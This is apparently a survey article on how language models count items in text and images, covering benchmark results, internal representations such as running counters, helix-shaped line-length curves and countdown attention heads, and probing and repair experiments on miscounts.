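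Despite these swings, models that count well with one encoding (the choice of item and separator) mostly count well with others. Dai and Fan attribute 77% of the variation in the logarithm of capacity to the model, 6% to the encoding and 18% to a remainder. The remainder includes scan-to-scan noise and effects specific to one pairing of model and encoding, such as Llama 4 Maverick's trouble with "aa". The encoding share is small partly because the same change can sharply reduce one model's capacity and barely affect another's. The section sign cut capacity to a third or less in five of the 16 models, but changed it by no more than 6% in three.

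The 77% also depends on which models are compared. The median capacities of these 16 range from 12 to 295, so differences between models are bound to account for most of the variation. Among six open models whose medians range only from 27 to 75, the model accounted for 39% of the variation and the encoding for 30%.

Across the 16 models, the number of tokens per item accounted for only about 1% of this variation within a model. Venkatesh found that in much smaller models, and at much shorter lengths, counting also depends on the particular symbols in the input. Given a word repeated ten times, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14 when spaces separated the repetitions and 10 when commas did, while Llama-3.2-1B answered 8 either way.

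### Naming a number and producing one

All these tests give the model a row of items and ask how many there are. *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zorzi and Testolin, 2025) compared this *naming* task with a *production* task, in which the model is given a number and has to write that many letters or words. Psychologists use both tasks to study how children learn to count. The study tested five main models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on totals from 10 to 100, with four sets of instructions. One told the model to count explicitly, using numbers or other markers. Another gave no advice, a third allowed only "mental" counting, and the fourth forbade counting.

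When told to count explicitly, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no production errors in any valid trial, and the open model Llama 3.3 70B made only one. In production, the model can number each item as it writes it ("1. Q, 2. Q, 3. Q") and stop at the target. The same instruction helped much less with naming, where the model first has to match its numbers to items that are already there.

In one reply, GPT-4.1 copied out a row of u's, numbered the letters in its copy from 1 to 32 and answered 32. It counted the copy correctly, but every row in the experiment had a multiple of ten items, so it must have miscopied the row.

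Models almost never used markers without being told to. When given no advice on how to count, only Gemini 2.5 Pro counted systematically in the production task, and only in one trial. The stronger models still came close to the target. GPT-5's average error was 5% to 6% of the target under all four instructions, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 21% with explicit counting to 132% when counting was forbidden.

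The Padova results are less useful for finding where exact counting ends. Using only multiples of ten favours a model that guesses round numbers, as many models do once they lose count. Steps of ten are also too coarse to show a collapse over as narrow a range as GPT-5.4's. Hou and colleagues found that errors grew with the target, which fits either a gradual or an abrupt decline.

### Newer models and models with tools

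Dai and Fan's catalogue includes Claude Fable 5 (317 items) and Grok 4.6 (226), but not late-2026 releases such as Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2. Counting tests of those models use images. On Roboflow's *Object Counting Benchmark*, updated in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 was right 92.8% of the time, Gemini 4 Neon 92.3% and GPT-6.2 Sol 88.3%. A model can miscount an image because it fails to see an object, so we can't infer from these scores how many items it can count in a row of text.

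*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models without tools on elementary tasks, including counting objects in pictures. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when passing a task required answering four versions of it correctly four times each. The test exaggerates everyday failure rates because it includes only prompts that at least one earlier model got wrong, but it does show that newer models still make elementary mistakes.

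Models can also count objects in images exactly up to a limit, beyond which their accuracy drops sharply. *Give the Model a Finger (2026)* tested models on pictures of dots and found that each had a different limit. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted exactly up to 150 dots when it answered directly and up to 80 when it wrote out its reasoning.

A model that can run code doesn't need to count, because a short program can count the row for it. In 30 trials, Hou and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a program to count the letters or words in a text. Only 11 of the programs handled both letters and words without further specification, and 10 of those 11 counted perfectly. The low number that handled both partly reflects the vague request.

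The program still has to receive the right row. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found that leading models copy random strings almost flawlessly but often stop early or run on too long when one letter repeats many times. Dai and Fan saw the same problem when they had two models copy a row of identical items into a tool call. One copied reliably up to 420 items, then dropped whole blocks, leaving the copy 50 to 200 items short. The other copied reliably up to 448, then duplicated items until its copy was up to 475 too long. A program would count either faulty copy correctly but return the wrong total for the original row. Passing the program a reference to the stored text avoids this because the model doesn't have to copy the row.

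## What internal states stand for the count?

Researchers have mostly looked for the count in tasks that models do well, such as counting up to nine fruits or breaking a line of text at the right width. When the model normally gets the answer right, researchers can change a hidden state and check whether the answer changes as they predicted. They have found the count in three forms: a number that goes up at each item, a position along a curve, and the distance left to a target.

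### A running count at each item

Hasani and colleagues first tried to read counts with the logit lens, but found it too noisy for numbers. They then built CountScope, which patches one item's hidden states over a placeholder in a nearly blank counting prompt and lets the model answer. For example, they can patch in the hidden states of the third "apple" from "apple, apple, apple". If those states contained only "apple", the model should answer 1.

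Qwen2.5 7B answers 3. When the question came before a list of identical items, each of the first five items gave its own number with a probability of 1.00. The probability fell to 0.96 for the sixth item, 0.94 for the seventh, and 0.84 for the eighth and ninth.

In a plain list, these results could reflect position rather than count. Lists with groups of fruits are better evidence of counting. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four peaches, the last peach usually decodes as 4, although it is the ninth item. The model seems to keep a separate count for each fruit and restart it after enough other fruits. With two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the last apple tends to decode as 4, not 6. If only one other fruit interrupts the apples, the count continues.

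A model can evidently have separate counts and still combine them. Hasani and colleagues found separate counts in Qwen2.5, which gave the right total 71% to 92% of the time when some fruits in a list repeated. Separate counts could still make the total harder to find. Llama 3 was right at most 6% of the time on the same kind of list, compared with at least 99% when every fruit was different.

### From the last item to the answer

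The hidden states at the last item in a list should encode the total. When Hasani and colleagues set those states to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 0.95 on average. Setting the hidden states of the whole question to zero lowered it by only 0.03.

They also swapped last items between lists of different lengths. To measure the effect of a swap, they use a causal influence score:

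$$\mathrm{CI}=\tfrac12\left[\Delta P(\text{predicted answer})-\Delta P(\text{original answer})\right]$$

ΔP is the change in an answer's probability after the swap. A score of 1 means the model switched completely from its original answer to the one the researchers predicted.

When a list of eight receives the last item of a list of five, the model's answer tends towards 7, the count at the item before. The answer should be 5 if the last item alone determined it. In the opposite swap, a list of five that receives the last item of a list of eight tends to produce 8. Hasani and colleagues conclude that the model uses the largest count anywhere in the list. The evidence is only moderate when they swap one item (scores of 0.25 and 0.54 for the two directions), but stronger when they swap two (0.49 and 0.80).

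Those scores come from prompts that put the question first. With the question last, swapping one item scored only 0.05 to 0.11. This makes the zeroing result harder to interpret, because it also came from prompts with the question last, where zeroing the last item ruins the answer but giving it a different count barely changes the answer. The zeros may be disrupting later layers. Swapping the hidden states of the entire list did transfer the other list's count, with a score of 0.61, so the information is in the list but may be spread over several items.

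### Continued counting

Hasani and colleagues then tested whether the model computes the count at each item from the count at the previous one. They replaced the hidden states of the first k items in one list with those of the last k items in another, then let the model process the rest of the first list.

Suppose the first list has seven apples, the second has five, and k is 2. The first two apples in the second list now carry the counts 6 and 7. If the model works out each count from the item's position in the list, the third apple should still carry 3. If it adds one to the previous count, the third apple should carry 8, and the final answer should be 7 + 5 − 2 = 10.

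The count continued from the transplanted items. With two items, the answer predicted by continuing the count had an average probability of 0.82 and the original answer had almost none, for a score of 0.90. With three items, the predicted answer had a probability of 1.00, but the score was lower, at 0.71, apparently because some source lists had only three items. For those lists, the predicted and original answers are the same, so there is no change to measure.

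Transplanting one item did not work. The score was 0.23 only because the original answer lost probability, while the predicted answer's probability stayed at 0.00. Hasani and colleagues describe the counter as memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the latest count, but this failure suggests that it depends on at least the last two.

The effect also nearly disappeared when the question came last, with scores of 0.10 to 0.16. Yet Qwen2.5 counted identical items with 92% accuracy in both orders. The model may count step by step only when the question comes first, and otherwise get the total another way.

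Dai and Fan saw a similar effect in larger open models. When they replaced the hidden states of the last few items in one row with those from another row, the model carried forward the other row's count.

Larger counts take more layers to form. Hasani and colleagues transferred an item's hidden states only up to a chosen layer and let the model compute the remaining layers. Small counts were readable from about layer 5 of 28, but a count of 9 only from about layer 16. This is consistent with the count moving up through the layers as it moves along the list. The hidden states for larger counts also lie closer together.

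The count is at least partly separate from the item that carries it. Subtracting the average hidden state of third items from that of sixth items gives a vector that represents three extra steps. Adding this vector to the hidden state of a third apple makes the model treat it more like a sixth. For shifts of one to four places, the scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.85. Vectors measured on fruits produced the intended number on lists of animals 68% of the time.

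### Commas as counters

The commas between items also encode counts. CountScope decodes the first comma as 1 and each later comma as the number of the next item, so the third comma decodes as 4. In lists of different fruits, the commas are much more reliable than the fruits. The eighth comma decodes as 9 with a probability of 0.90, compared with 0.12 for the ninth fruit. Decoding only the items therefore makes the model's count of mixed lists look much worse than it is.

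Hasani and colleagues tested whether the model uses the commas by overwriting every comma's hidden states with those of the first comma. The probability of the right answer fell by an average of 0.75 for lists of identical items and 0.97 for mixed lists. With identical items, the drop was 0.26 for a list of three but close to 1 for lists of six or more.

Hasani and colleagues call the commas a shortcut, which seems right for Qwen2.5. Without separators, Qwen2.5 counted identical items correctly at least 97% of the time, better than it did with commas. But when other separators randomly replaced some of the commas, its accuracy fell to 8%. It can count without commas, but it relies on them when they are there, even if they are irregular. Llama 3 depends on them more heavily, since its accuracy without separators was 19% to 25%. These differences might help explain why changing the separator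 affected some of Dai and Fan's models far more than others.

Models that take images seem to have a noisier version of the same counter. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the internal states for the first five objects in a picture yielded each object's number in the count with probabilities between 0.34 and 0.76. The background patches around the objects often carried the count more strongly than the objects themselves. Drawing lines that divided a picture into four regions raised the model's accuracy on 10 to 20 objects from 10% to 50%. Hasani and colleagues think this helps because the model can then count each region separately.

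### Line length as a position on a curve

Gurnee and colleagues studied much larger counts. Claude 3.5 Haiku can break lines correctly in text wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line. After the model's second layer (numbered layer 1), a linear probe predicts the number of characters in the line so far with an R² of 0.985. If the counts are spread evenly from 1 to 150, this corresponds to a typical error of about five characters. A classifier with one category for each count also had a typical error of five.

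They also used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to break the hidden states into features. Ten of these features depend on the character count. Each is active over a range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges overlap so that about two features are active at once. Together, their activation strengths indicate the model's position in the line. The ranges get wider as the count rises, so the features distinguish large counts less precisely than small ones. Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, the neurons in a mouse's brain that fire when the mouse is in a particular spot.

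The same information can be described as a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these averages differ most. Six directions captured 95% of the variation. Within those six dimensions, the averages follow a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles.

Gurnee and colleagues think a curve is a good compromise between placing the counts on a straight line and giving each count its own dimension. A line would need enough space between neighbouring counts to tell 41 from 42, which would make the vectors for high counts extremely long. The network also rescales its hidden states, which would squeeze the far end of the line together. Separate dimensions would avoid this, but the model would need 150 of them. On a curve that bends through six dimensions, the vectors can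 have similar lengths while neighbouring counts stay distinguishable.

Experiments on a passage wrapped at 50 characters confirmed that the model uses these dimensions. The current line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum", which needs ten more with a space and a full stop. The word doesn't fit, so the model predicts a line break. Moving the count to a different point on the curve changed this prediction, even when only those six dimensions were edited. Removing the six dimensions worsened the model's predictions mainly where the next token was a line break.

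### Comparing the count with the line width

The tokens for earlier line breaks encode the line's width on a separate curve from the count's. The two curves lie in largely different directions in the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 between the vector for a count and the vector for a width.

Some attention heads, called boundary heads, align the curve for the current count with the curve for the line width. Each head turns the count into a query and the width into a key. The cosine similarity between the two then reaches almost 1, but each count best matches a slightly larger width.

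A simplified version on a circle shows why this detects the end of a line. Let the character count i and the width w be points on the circle,

$$u(i)=(\cos\omega i,\ \sin\omega i),\qquad u(w)=(\cos\omega w,\ \sin\omega w)$$

where ω is the angle per character. Suppose the head rotates the count forward by ε characters before comparing the two. The attention score is then

$$u(i+\varepsilon)\cdot u(w)=\cos\big(\omega\,(w-i-\varepsilon)\big)$$

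The score is highest when w − i = ε, that is, when exactly ε characters remain. The same head therefore works for any line width. If the counts were on a straight line, the score would depend on the product of i and w, so it would keep rising as the line of text got longer, with no peak near the end.

A single head can't determine the distance, because the cosine is symmetric around its peak. In the simplified version, a head with ε = 11 gives the same score to 5 remaining characters as to 17, and one of Claude 3.5 Haiku's boundary heads has the same ambiguity. Other heads peak at different distances, and the heads' combined output separates the two cases.

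Near the end of the network, the model compares the number of characters left on the line with the length of the next word. It represents these two quantities along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a place with a line break above a place without one 91% of the time.

### Building the count from attention

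Attention heads in the first two layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku do most of the character counting, and their outputs affect the count four times as much as those of the MLP blocks. The model does not seem to count characters by adding one token after another.

In the first few tokens of a line, a head in the first layer attends to the previous line break. Further along, it spreads its attention over recent tokens instead. The amount of attention on the line break therefore roughly indicates how many tokens have passed, and the average token is about four characters long. For example, one head attends to the line break for about four tokens, and during that span it contributes an estimate of about 16 characters. The head also adjusts for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

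Other heads do the same over different distances. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Adding the second-layer heads that refine this estimate brings the total to 11 heads and raises the R² to 0.97.

Gurnee and colleagues used this account of the mechanism to find a way to interfere with it. In listings of changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" mark a place where the line count might restart, and some of the counting heads attend to them. Inserting "@@" in the aluminum passage, without changing the length of the line, drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the model's prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The few that disrupted the prediction most came mainly from code, and many of them also changed where the heads attended.

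### The same curve in open models

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, so other researchers have looked for the curve in open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped documents at 150 characters and tested several model families. The Gemma 2 models predicted 71% to 78% of the line breaks correctly, but the older GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20%. GPT-2 XL got 20% right, while the smaller Pythia-410m got 64%, so size doesn't explain the difference. T-Tech suspects that training data matters more.

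Probes could predict the position in the line from the hidden states of every model T-Tech examined, though less accurately than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best R² ranged from 0.36 in GPT-2 to 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B. Even an R² of 0.87 means a typical error of about 16 characters if the positions are spread evenly. The most accurate probe never used either of the first two layers. In all the models except GPT-2, three directions captured 94% to 98% of the variation between average hidden states. In the stronger models, these averages followed a smooth, helix-like curve.

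The shape alone is weak evidence that these models count the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Gurnee and colleagues show that a rippling curve appears whenever many vectors that resemble only their neighbours must fit into a few dimensions. Almost any quantity that changes smoothly could produce such a curve, whether or not the model uses it. T-Tech measured the hidden states without changing them, and describes its probe results as correlational.

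Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran the missing test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. They found a similar helix at layer 5, with three directions capturing 96.8% of the variation. Removing those directions sharply increased the model's line-breaking error at each width tested, while removing three random directions had little or no effect.

Todd and colleagues also tried to improve the model by making the helix more regular. Llama's line breaks missed the right place by an average of 13.5 characters. When they trained a small set of added weights to bring the hidden states closer to an ideal helix, the error fell to 7.3, although the training never rewarded correct line breaks. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9.

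Ordinary training on line breaks worked better still, with an error of 4.6, and hardly changed the helix. An ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variation in the relevant directions before this training and 73% after it, compared with 93% after training on the shape. Llama evidently needs the helix to break lines well, but most of its errors don't come from irregularities in the helix.

### Countdown heads

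Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B that respond to the distance left to a target. They gave the model prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". The model almost always hit targets below 11 words, and at 24 words its median error was still less than four.

To find where the model stores the target length, the researchers patched in hidden states from a prompt with a shorter target. For example, they let the model write the first six words of a ten-word sentence, then replaced the hidden state of the prompt token "-word" with the one from a prompt asking for seven words. If this made "telescope" more likely as the seventh word, the patched state must have carried the target. The patch had this effect from about layer 4 to layer 18 and almost none afterwards,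 so later tokens must get the target from "-word" by layer 18.

Dunefsky and colleagues then measured how much each attention head in layer 18 carried from "-word" to the words of the sentence, and found that only three carried a noticeable amount. One was most active fairly early in the sentence, another became active around the middle, and the third peaked just before the end. Their combined output grew as the sentence approached its target length, in both short and long sentences. The patching shows that the model uses the target length stored at "-word". The evidence for the individual heads is weaker because it comes from measuring the size of their output, not from switching them off.

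The model can infer a target length that the prompt doesn't state as a number. After two random strings of the same length, it predicts that the third will be about as long. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the hidden states at the closing quotation marks of two long strings with hidden states from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end close to the shorter length. The closing marks therefore carry the length of a string, much as line breaks carry the width of a line in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

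The geometry also matches. The heads' keys for different target lengths lie on one curve, and their queries for different positions lie on another. In two of the three heads, each query best matches the key whose target length equals the current position. The third head, which is active earlier, pairs positions with somewhat longer targets, as a boundary head does. This alignment is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the curves alone, because it lets a head detect that the end is near.

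To look for other uses of the countdown, Dunefsky and colleagues built probes from the attention output of layer 18 near the end of a sentence. They ran the probes on 10,000 passages of ordinary text and 5,000 chatbot conversations. The probes responded near the end of:

- tweets quoted in news articles
- DNA sequences of equal length
- cryptographic hashes, which have a fixed number of characters
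- cells in text tables
- series of coin tosses

The researchers selected these examples because they were interesting, so the examples show how varied the uses are but not how common they are. The probes also read the output of the whole attention layer, so some responses may come from heads other than the three the researchers identified.

A model may also track how much of its own reply is left. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes to predict the number of remaining tokens in replies from models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes beat a constant guess on every dataset tested, and shifting Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states along the probe's direction made its replies longer or shorter. But probes trained on replies that count up or down to a number did no better than a constant guess on ordinary text. The probes may therefore detect a general estimate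 of length rather than an exact countdown.

### How the forms of count differ

| Form of count | Task and model | Where it appears | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running count | Lists of up to 9 fruits, Qwen2.5 7B | Items and commas | Right number has a probability of 0.84 to 1.00 for identical items |
| Position on a curve | Lines of up to 150 characters, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Tokens along the line | Typical error of about 5 characters |
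| Distance to a target | Sentences of a set length, Llama 3.1 70B | Output of attention heads | Almost exact below 11 words, median error under 4 at 24 |

These forms can occur together. Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates the distance to the end of a line by comparing two positions on curves. A running count could also lie on a curve. The hidden states that represent it get closer together as the count grows, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku's features become broader at larger counts.

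The bigger difference is how the count arises. In Hasani and colleagues' fruit lists, the count at later items continues from a transplanted count, and larger counts need more layers. Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the length of a line within two layers, by measuring how far each token is from the last line break. If someone transplanted a false count into the middle of a line, the estimates at later tokens should mostly return to the true length, because those tokens can still attend to the line break.

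The two methods should also produce different errors. A running counter that misses one item will stay one short for the rest of the list. An estimate based on distance will tend to be a little too high or too low, and the error at one token won't necessarily carry over to the next.

Neither mechanism, as measured so far, explains how a model can count 200 identical items exactly. If the errors in Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimate of line length are normally distributed with a standard deviation of five characters, the estimate would round to the right number only about 8% of the time. The running counter is precise enough, but Hasani and colleagues traced it only up to nine items.

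Combining coarse and fine signals could be more precise. Todd and colleagues also studied how Llama 3.1 8B adds numbers to work out dates, such as the month four months after June. The model represents the sum partly as positions on several circles, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. A circle that repeats every 10 gives the last digit but not the tens or hundreds. If a model stored counts this way, it could undercount by a hundred and still get the last digit right, as Gemini 3.7 Flash often does. This is a guess, because Todd and colleagues found the circles in a different model that was doing addition.

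## Does the model hold the right count when it answers wrongly?

The experiments in the last section mostly examined counts that models get right. In 2026, several groups studied prompts that models get wrong and concluded that the model usually represents the right count internally but fails to carry it through to the output. If so, a small repair near the end of the network should fix these errors. There is fairly good evidence that researchers can read the right count from the hidden states for lists of up to about 15 items, but the attempted repairs are much less convincing.

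### Models have favourite wrong answers

Ait Hou and colleagues gave the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items to seven open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The models made different errors, which suggests that they don't all miscount for the same reason. With lists of common words, Qwen2.5-32B was right every time at 10 items, 5% of the time at 11 and 75% of the time at 12. It usually answered 12 when there were 11 items. Llama 3.1 70B's wrong answers were almost all too low, while those of OLMo 2 32B clustered on 8, 9 and 11. A classifier given 40 wrong answers from one of the seven models identified the model 93% of the time.

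These patterns can differ within a model family. Gemma 2 27B tends to answer with even numbers, as Qwen does, but Gemma 2 9B gives the same mid-range number for most of the longer lists.

Smaller models make cruder errors. Venkatesh asked five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to count ten repetitions of "apple" separated by spaces. Qwen2.5-3B and 7B got it right, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 14. Llama-3.2-1B also answered 8 for rows of 8, 9, 11, 12 and 15. This tendency weakened in longer rows. Beyond about 30 items the answers drifted upwards, and Llama-3.2-3B gave numbers above 40 for rows of 35 to 40.

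The letter-counting questions from Datta and colleagues had only three possible answers, all equally common. The base versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 answered "1" to nearly every question, and the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly among the three. Both patterns score close to 33%. Instruction-tuned versions scored about 40%, mostly by alternating between "1" and "2".

Training seems to strengthen some of these preferences. In Qwen2.5-32B, the gap in accuracy between even and odd lengths was 47 percentage points before instruction training and 77 points after. Ait Hou and colleagues looked for a cause in a sample of 50,000 OLMo training documents. How often a number appeared there did not predict how well the model counted to it, for counts of 8 or more.

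If a model gives one number unusually often, that doesn't show where the count is lost, because a model that doesn't represent the count at all would still have to output something.

### Reading the count on prompts the model gets wrong

Ait Hou and colleagues fitted ridge probes to the last layer, at the position where the model is about to answer, using 520 lists of common words. They then looked only at the lists that each model had got wrong. Depending on the model, the rounded estimate was the right count for 85% to 96% of these lists, compared with about 7% for probes trained on shuffled counts. In Qwen2.5-32B, the probe works well at exactly the lengths where the model fails:

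| Items in the list | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer correct | 100% | 5% | 75% | 25% | 85% | 0% |
| Probe's estimate correct | 93% | 85% | 75% | 85% | 88% | 93% |

On these errors, the true count differs from the number the model writes, so the probe can't succeed just by detecting the answer the model is about to write. Ait Hou and colleagues also trained probes to predict the number the model would write, and these were right on only 40% to 76% of the same errors.

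The probe results suggest that the hidden states carry the true count more clearly than the wrong one, but the probe may be reading them before the network has made the mistake. Qwen2.5 writes 12 as two tokens, so when it miscounts 11 items as 12, the first digit is correct and the error comes one forward pass later. The probe reads the hidden state before either digit is written.

The common words in these lists usually take one token each, so the probe may be detecting the length of the text. That matters less here because the length of such a list gives the right answer, though the network would still need some way to use the length as a count.

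Venkatesh's probes are less precise than their R² suggests. At the layers where the wrong number takes over, R² is 0.997 in Llama-3.2-1B, 0.977 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.95 in Llama-3.2-3B. For counts from 3 to 15, these values mean typical errors of about 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 items. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding the probe's output would give the right count about 99%, 62% and 45% of the time. Venkatesh's conclusion that the model represents the count correctly therefore fits Llama-3.2-1B much better than Llama-3.2-3B. These results come from 13 prompts per model, and the count equals the length of the row in every prompt.

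When the model counts letters, some of the information is lost before the output stage. In the early layers of Qwen2.5-3B, probes from Datta and colleagues gave the number of letters within a single token with over 90% accuracy. For the whole word, their accuracy was above 80% at the word's last token but stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. The probes were still far more accurate there than the model's answers, but the drop means that the last layers can't be responsible for the whole failure.

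*RepProbe*, the study of repeated actions in videos, reports the largest gaps between the probe's accuracy and the model's. In one set of synthetic four-second clips, shapes flash, swing or bounce up to 20 times. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were within one of the true count for 17.5% of these clips, and the probe's were for 92.5%. But the model receives only 16 frames per clip, too few to show 20 separate flashes. A probe trained on labelled examples can still learn what pattern 20 flashes leave in 16 frames, which is different from counting them.

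The comparison is fairer for up to six repetitions, where *RepProbe* still found that the probe outscored the model, 93.9% to 58.4%. Even there, every clip has the same length, so a faster rhythm always means a higher count, and the probe could be detecting rhythm instead. On real exercise videos, where clips differ in length, the probe scored 44.7% and the model 24.2% over all counts.

### The right digit leads, then loses

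If a model loses the right count only in its late layers, applying its output head to the middle layers might show the right number ranked above the wrong one. Ait Hou and colleagues tested this for the second digit, using lists of 11, 13 and 15 items that a model had miscounted. They supplied the "1" and applied the output head at each layer, a method called the logit lens. In Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B, the right digit led in the middle layers and the wrong one overtook it only in the late layers. By the final layer, the wrong digit had an average probability of 77% to 92%.

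This is good evidence of late overwriting, since the logit lens, unlike a probe, involves no training. For a list of 11, simple copying might put the right second digit ahead, because it is the same digit the model has just written, but copying wouldn't favor the right digit for 13 or 15.

Venkatesh points to one MLP block in each of the three failing models, 85% to 93% of the way through the network. Venkatesh found it by applying the logit lens to the hidden state before a layer's attention heads, after them, and after the MLP block. In layer 14 of Llama-3.2-1B, the leading number was 12 both before and after the attention heads but 8 after the MLP block, so the MLP block introduced the 8.

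The right answer, however, was 10, and the output head's leading number entering that layer was 12 whether the row had 8, 9, 10, 12 or 15 items. By that measure, the block replaced one wrong number with another, although 10 remained among the five most likely tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, a block in layer 26 changed 10 to 14 for a row of ten, which looks more like the loss of a right answer, but the leading number entering that layer was also 10 for rows of 11 and 12. The probes detect differences between these rows that don't change the leading number.

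Datta and colleagues also describe late suppression, but their measure partly guarantees it. They took about 100 questions that each model had answered wrongly and tracked

$$\Delta_p=P(\text{model's final answer})-P(\text{right answer})$$

through the layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of the model's usual answer by about 30 percentage points, and in Llama-3.2-3B by about 7. They call the components behind this a "negative circuit".

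Δ_p has to be positive at the end because the model got all these questions wrong. In a middle layer where no number is likely yet, the probabilities of the right and wrong answers are both close to zero, so Δ_p is too. Δ_p would therefore grow even if the right answer had never been ahead. Activation patching gives Datta and colleagues some independent support. One attention head in the last layers of Qwen2.5-3B made the model favour the right answer less, with a restoration score of about −0.10 to −0.15. They didn't test a repair.

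### Switching off the late block

If a late block overwrites the right count, removing the block should restore the count. Venkatesh tried this in both Llama models by setting the block's output to zero, and in the 3B model also by replacing the output with its average over prompts that list different words.

| Items | 1B, block intact | 1B, block at zero | 3B, block at zero | 3B, block at average |
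|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

In the 1B model, removing the block never produced the right answer. It changed the model's answer from 8 to 16 for the two longest rows and made the one correct answer wrong. For rows of 9 to 11, the model still answered 8, so the rest of the network must be able to produce that error without the block.

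In the last column, three of the six answers are right and the other three are off by one. The same average replaced the block's output in every row, so the differences between the answers must come from elsewhere in the network. Llama-3.2-3B therefore seems to carry a usable estimate of the count that this block normally hides. That estimate isn't always correct, though, and the test covered only six prompts.

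Changes to the prompt suggest the same thing about this model. Llama-3.2-3B counted ten apples correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated them. When spaces separated them, it answered 14, 8, 8, 10 and 10 to five phrasings of the request. The model can evidently answer correctly for this row, but whether it does depends on details unrelated to the number of apples.

Venkatesh also found that Llama-3.2-1B answered 10 when the repeated item was "1" or "0", and 9 when it was "7". Venkatesh takes this to mean that the wrong answer is tied to repeated words. But a row of ones or zeros might also make the token "10" more likely whatever the count, and a test with ten items can't distinguish the two explanations.

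### A repair that breaks more than it fixes

Ait Hou and colleagues tried reversing a late MLP block instead of removing it. The block normally adds a vector m to the hidden state h. They scaled that contribution by a factor s:

$$h' = h + s\,m$$

Setting s = 1 leaves the model unchanged, and s = 0 turns the block off. They used s = −0.5, which reverses the block's effect on the hidden state and halves its strength. For each model, they took the lists of 11, 13 and 15 common words that it had answered wrongly and split them in half. They used one half to find the layer where the reversal corrected the most answers, then tested that layer on the other half.

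| Model | Share of errors fixed |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 5.5% |

Ait Hou and colleagues' first trials had looked much better. With eight errors from each model, the reversal fixed six in Qwen2.5-32B and about 69% in Gemma 2 27B. But choosing the best of many layers on so few examples makes almost any intervention look good, so they are right to rely on the larger test.

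In Qwen2.5-32B, the reversal corrected 84 wrong answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. A gentler version, which varied s for the same kind of block, raised accuracy on even counts from 75.5% to 86.5% but lowered it on odd counts from 65.3% to 58.1%. These changes mostly replace one preference among numbers with another. If the block were only hiding a right answer, weakening it should help at all lengths.

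Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 27B both tend to turn odd counts into even ones, yet the same repair helps one much more than the other. Ait Hou and colleagues then tried to predict where the repair would work. They expected it to help Mistral Small 24B very little, but it fixed 28% of that model's errors.

Another experiment tested steering, which added the difference between the average hidden state for the right count and the average for the number the model had given. This fixed 28% to 43% of the errors. Steering this way requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it isn't a usable fix. It also reduced accuracy from 100% to 35% in a sample that Gemma had counted correctly.

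In another test, which may be their most informative, they edited the hidden state so that the probe would give the right count, but this didn't correct the model's answers. Dai and Fan saw the same thing when they edited the count at the final token in other models. A probe can evidently recover the count from a direction that has little effect on the answer, so it's hard to say that the model has the count ready and merely fails to print it.

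Asking the models to list the items before answering worked far better than any of these changes. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma 2 27B then got 98% to 100% of both even and odd counts right.

### Is the output head misaligned with the count?

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, attributes the model's wrong counts to the output head. The main experiments use Qwen3-8B and short passages that mention, for example, several cats among other animals. When asked how many cats there are and restricted to the digits 1 to 9, the model was right 13.7% of the time. Rounding a probe's estimate gave the right count 98.7% of the time.

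The output head has one row of weights for each token, and the logit for the digit k is the dot product of its row with the final hidden state, W_k · h. If the hidden state moves along some direction as the count rises, only the logits whose rows have a component along that direction will change. Garcia measured the cosine between the probe's direction and the rows for number tokens. It averaged 0.016 and did not exceed 0.032 at any layer, so the probe's direction is nearly at right angles to those rows. Garcia concludes that the model stores the count in a form that the output head can't use to set the digit logits.

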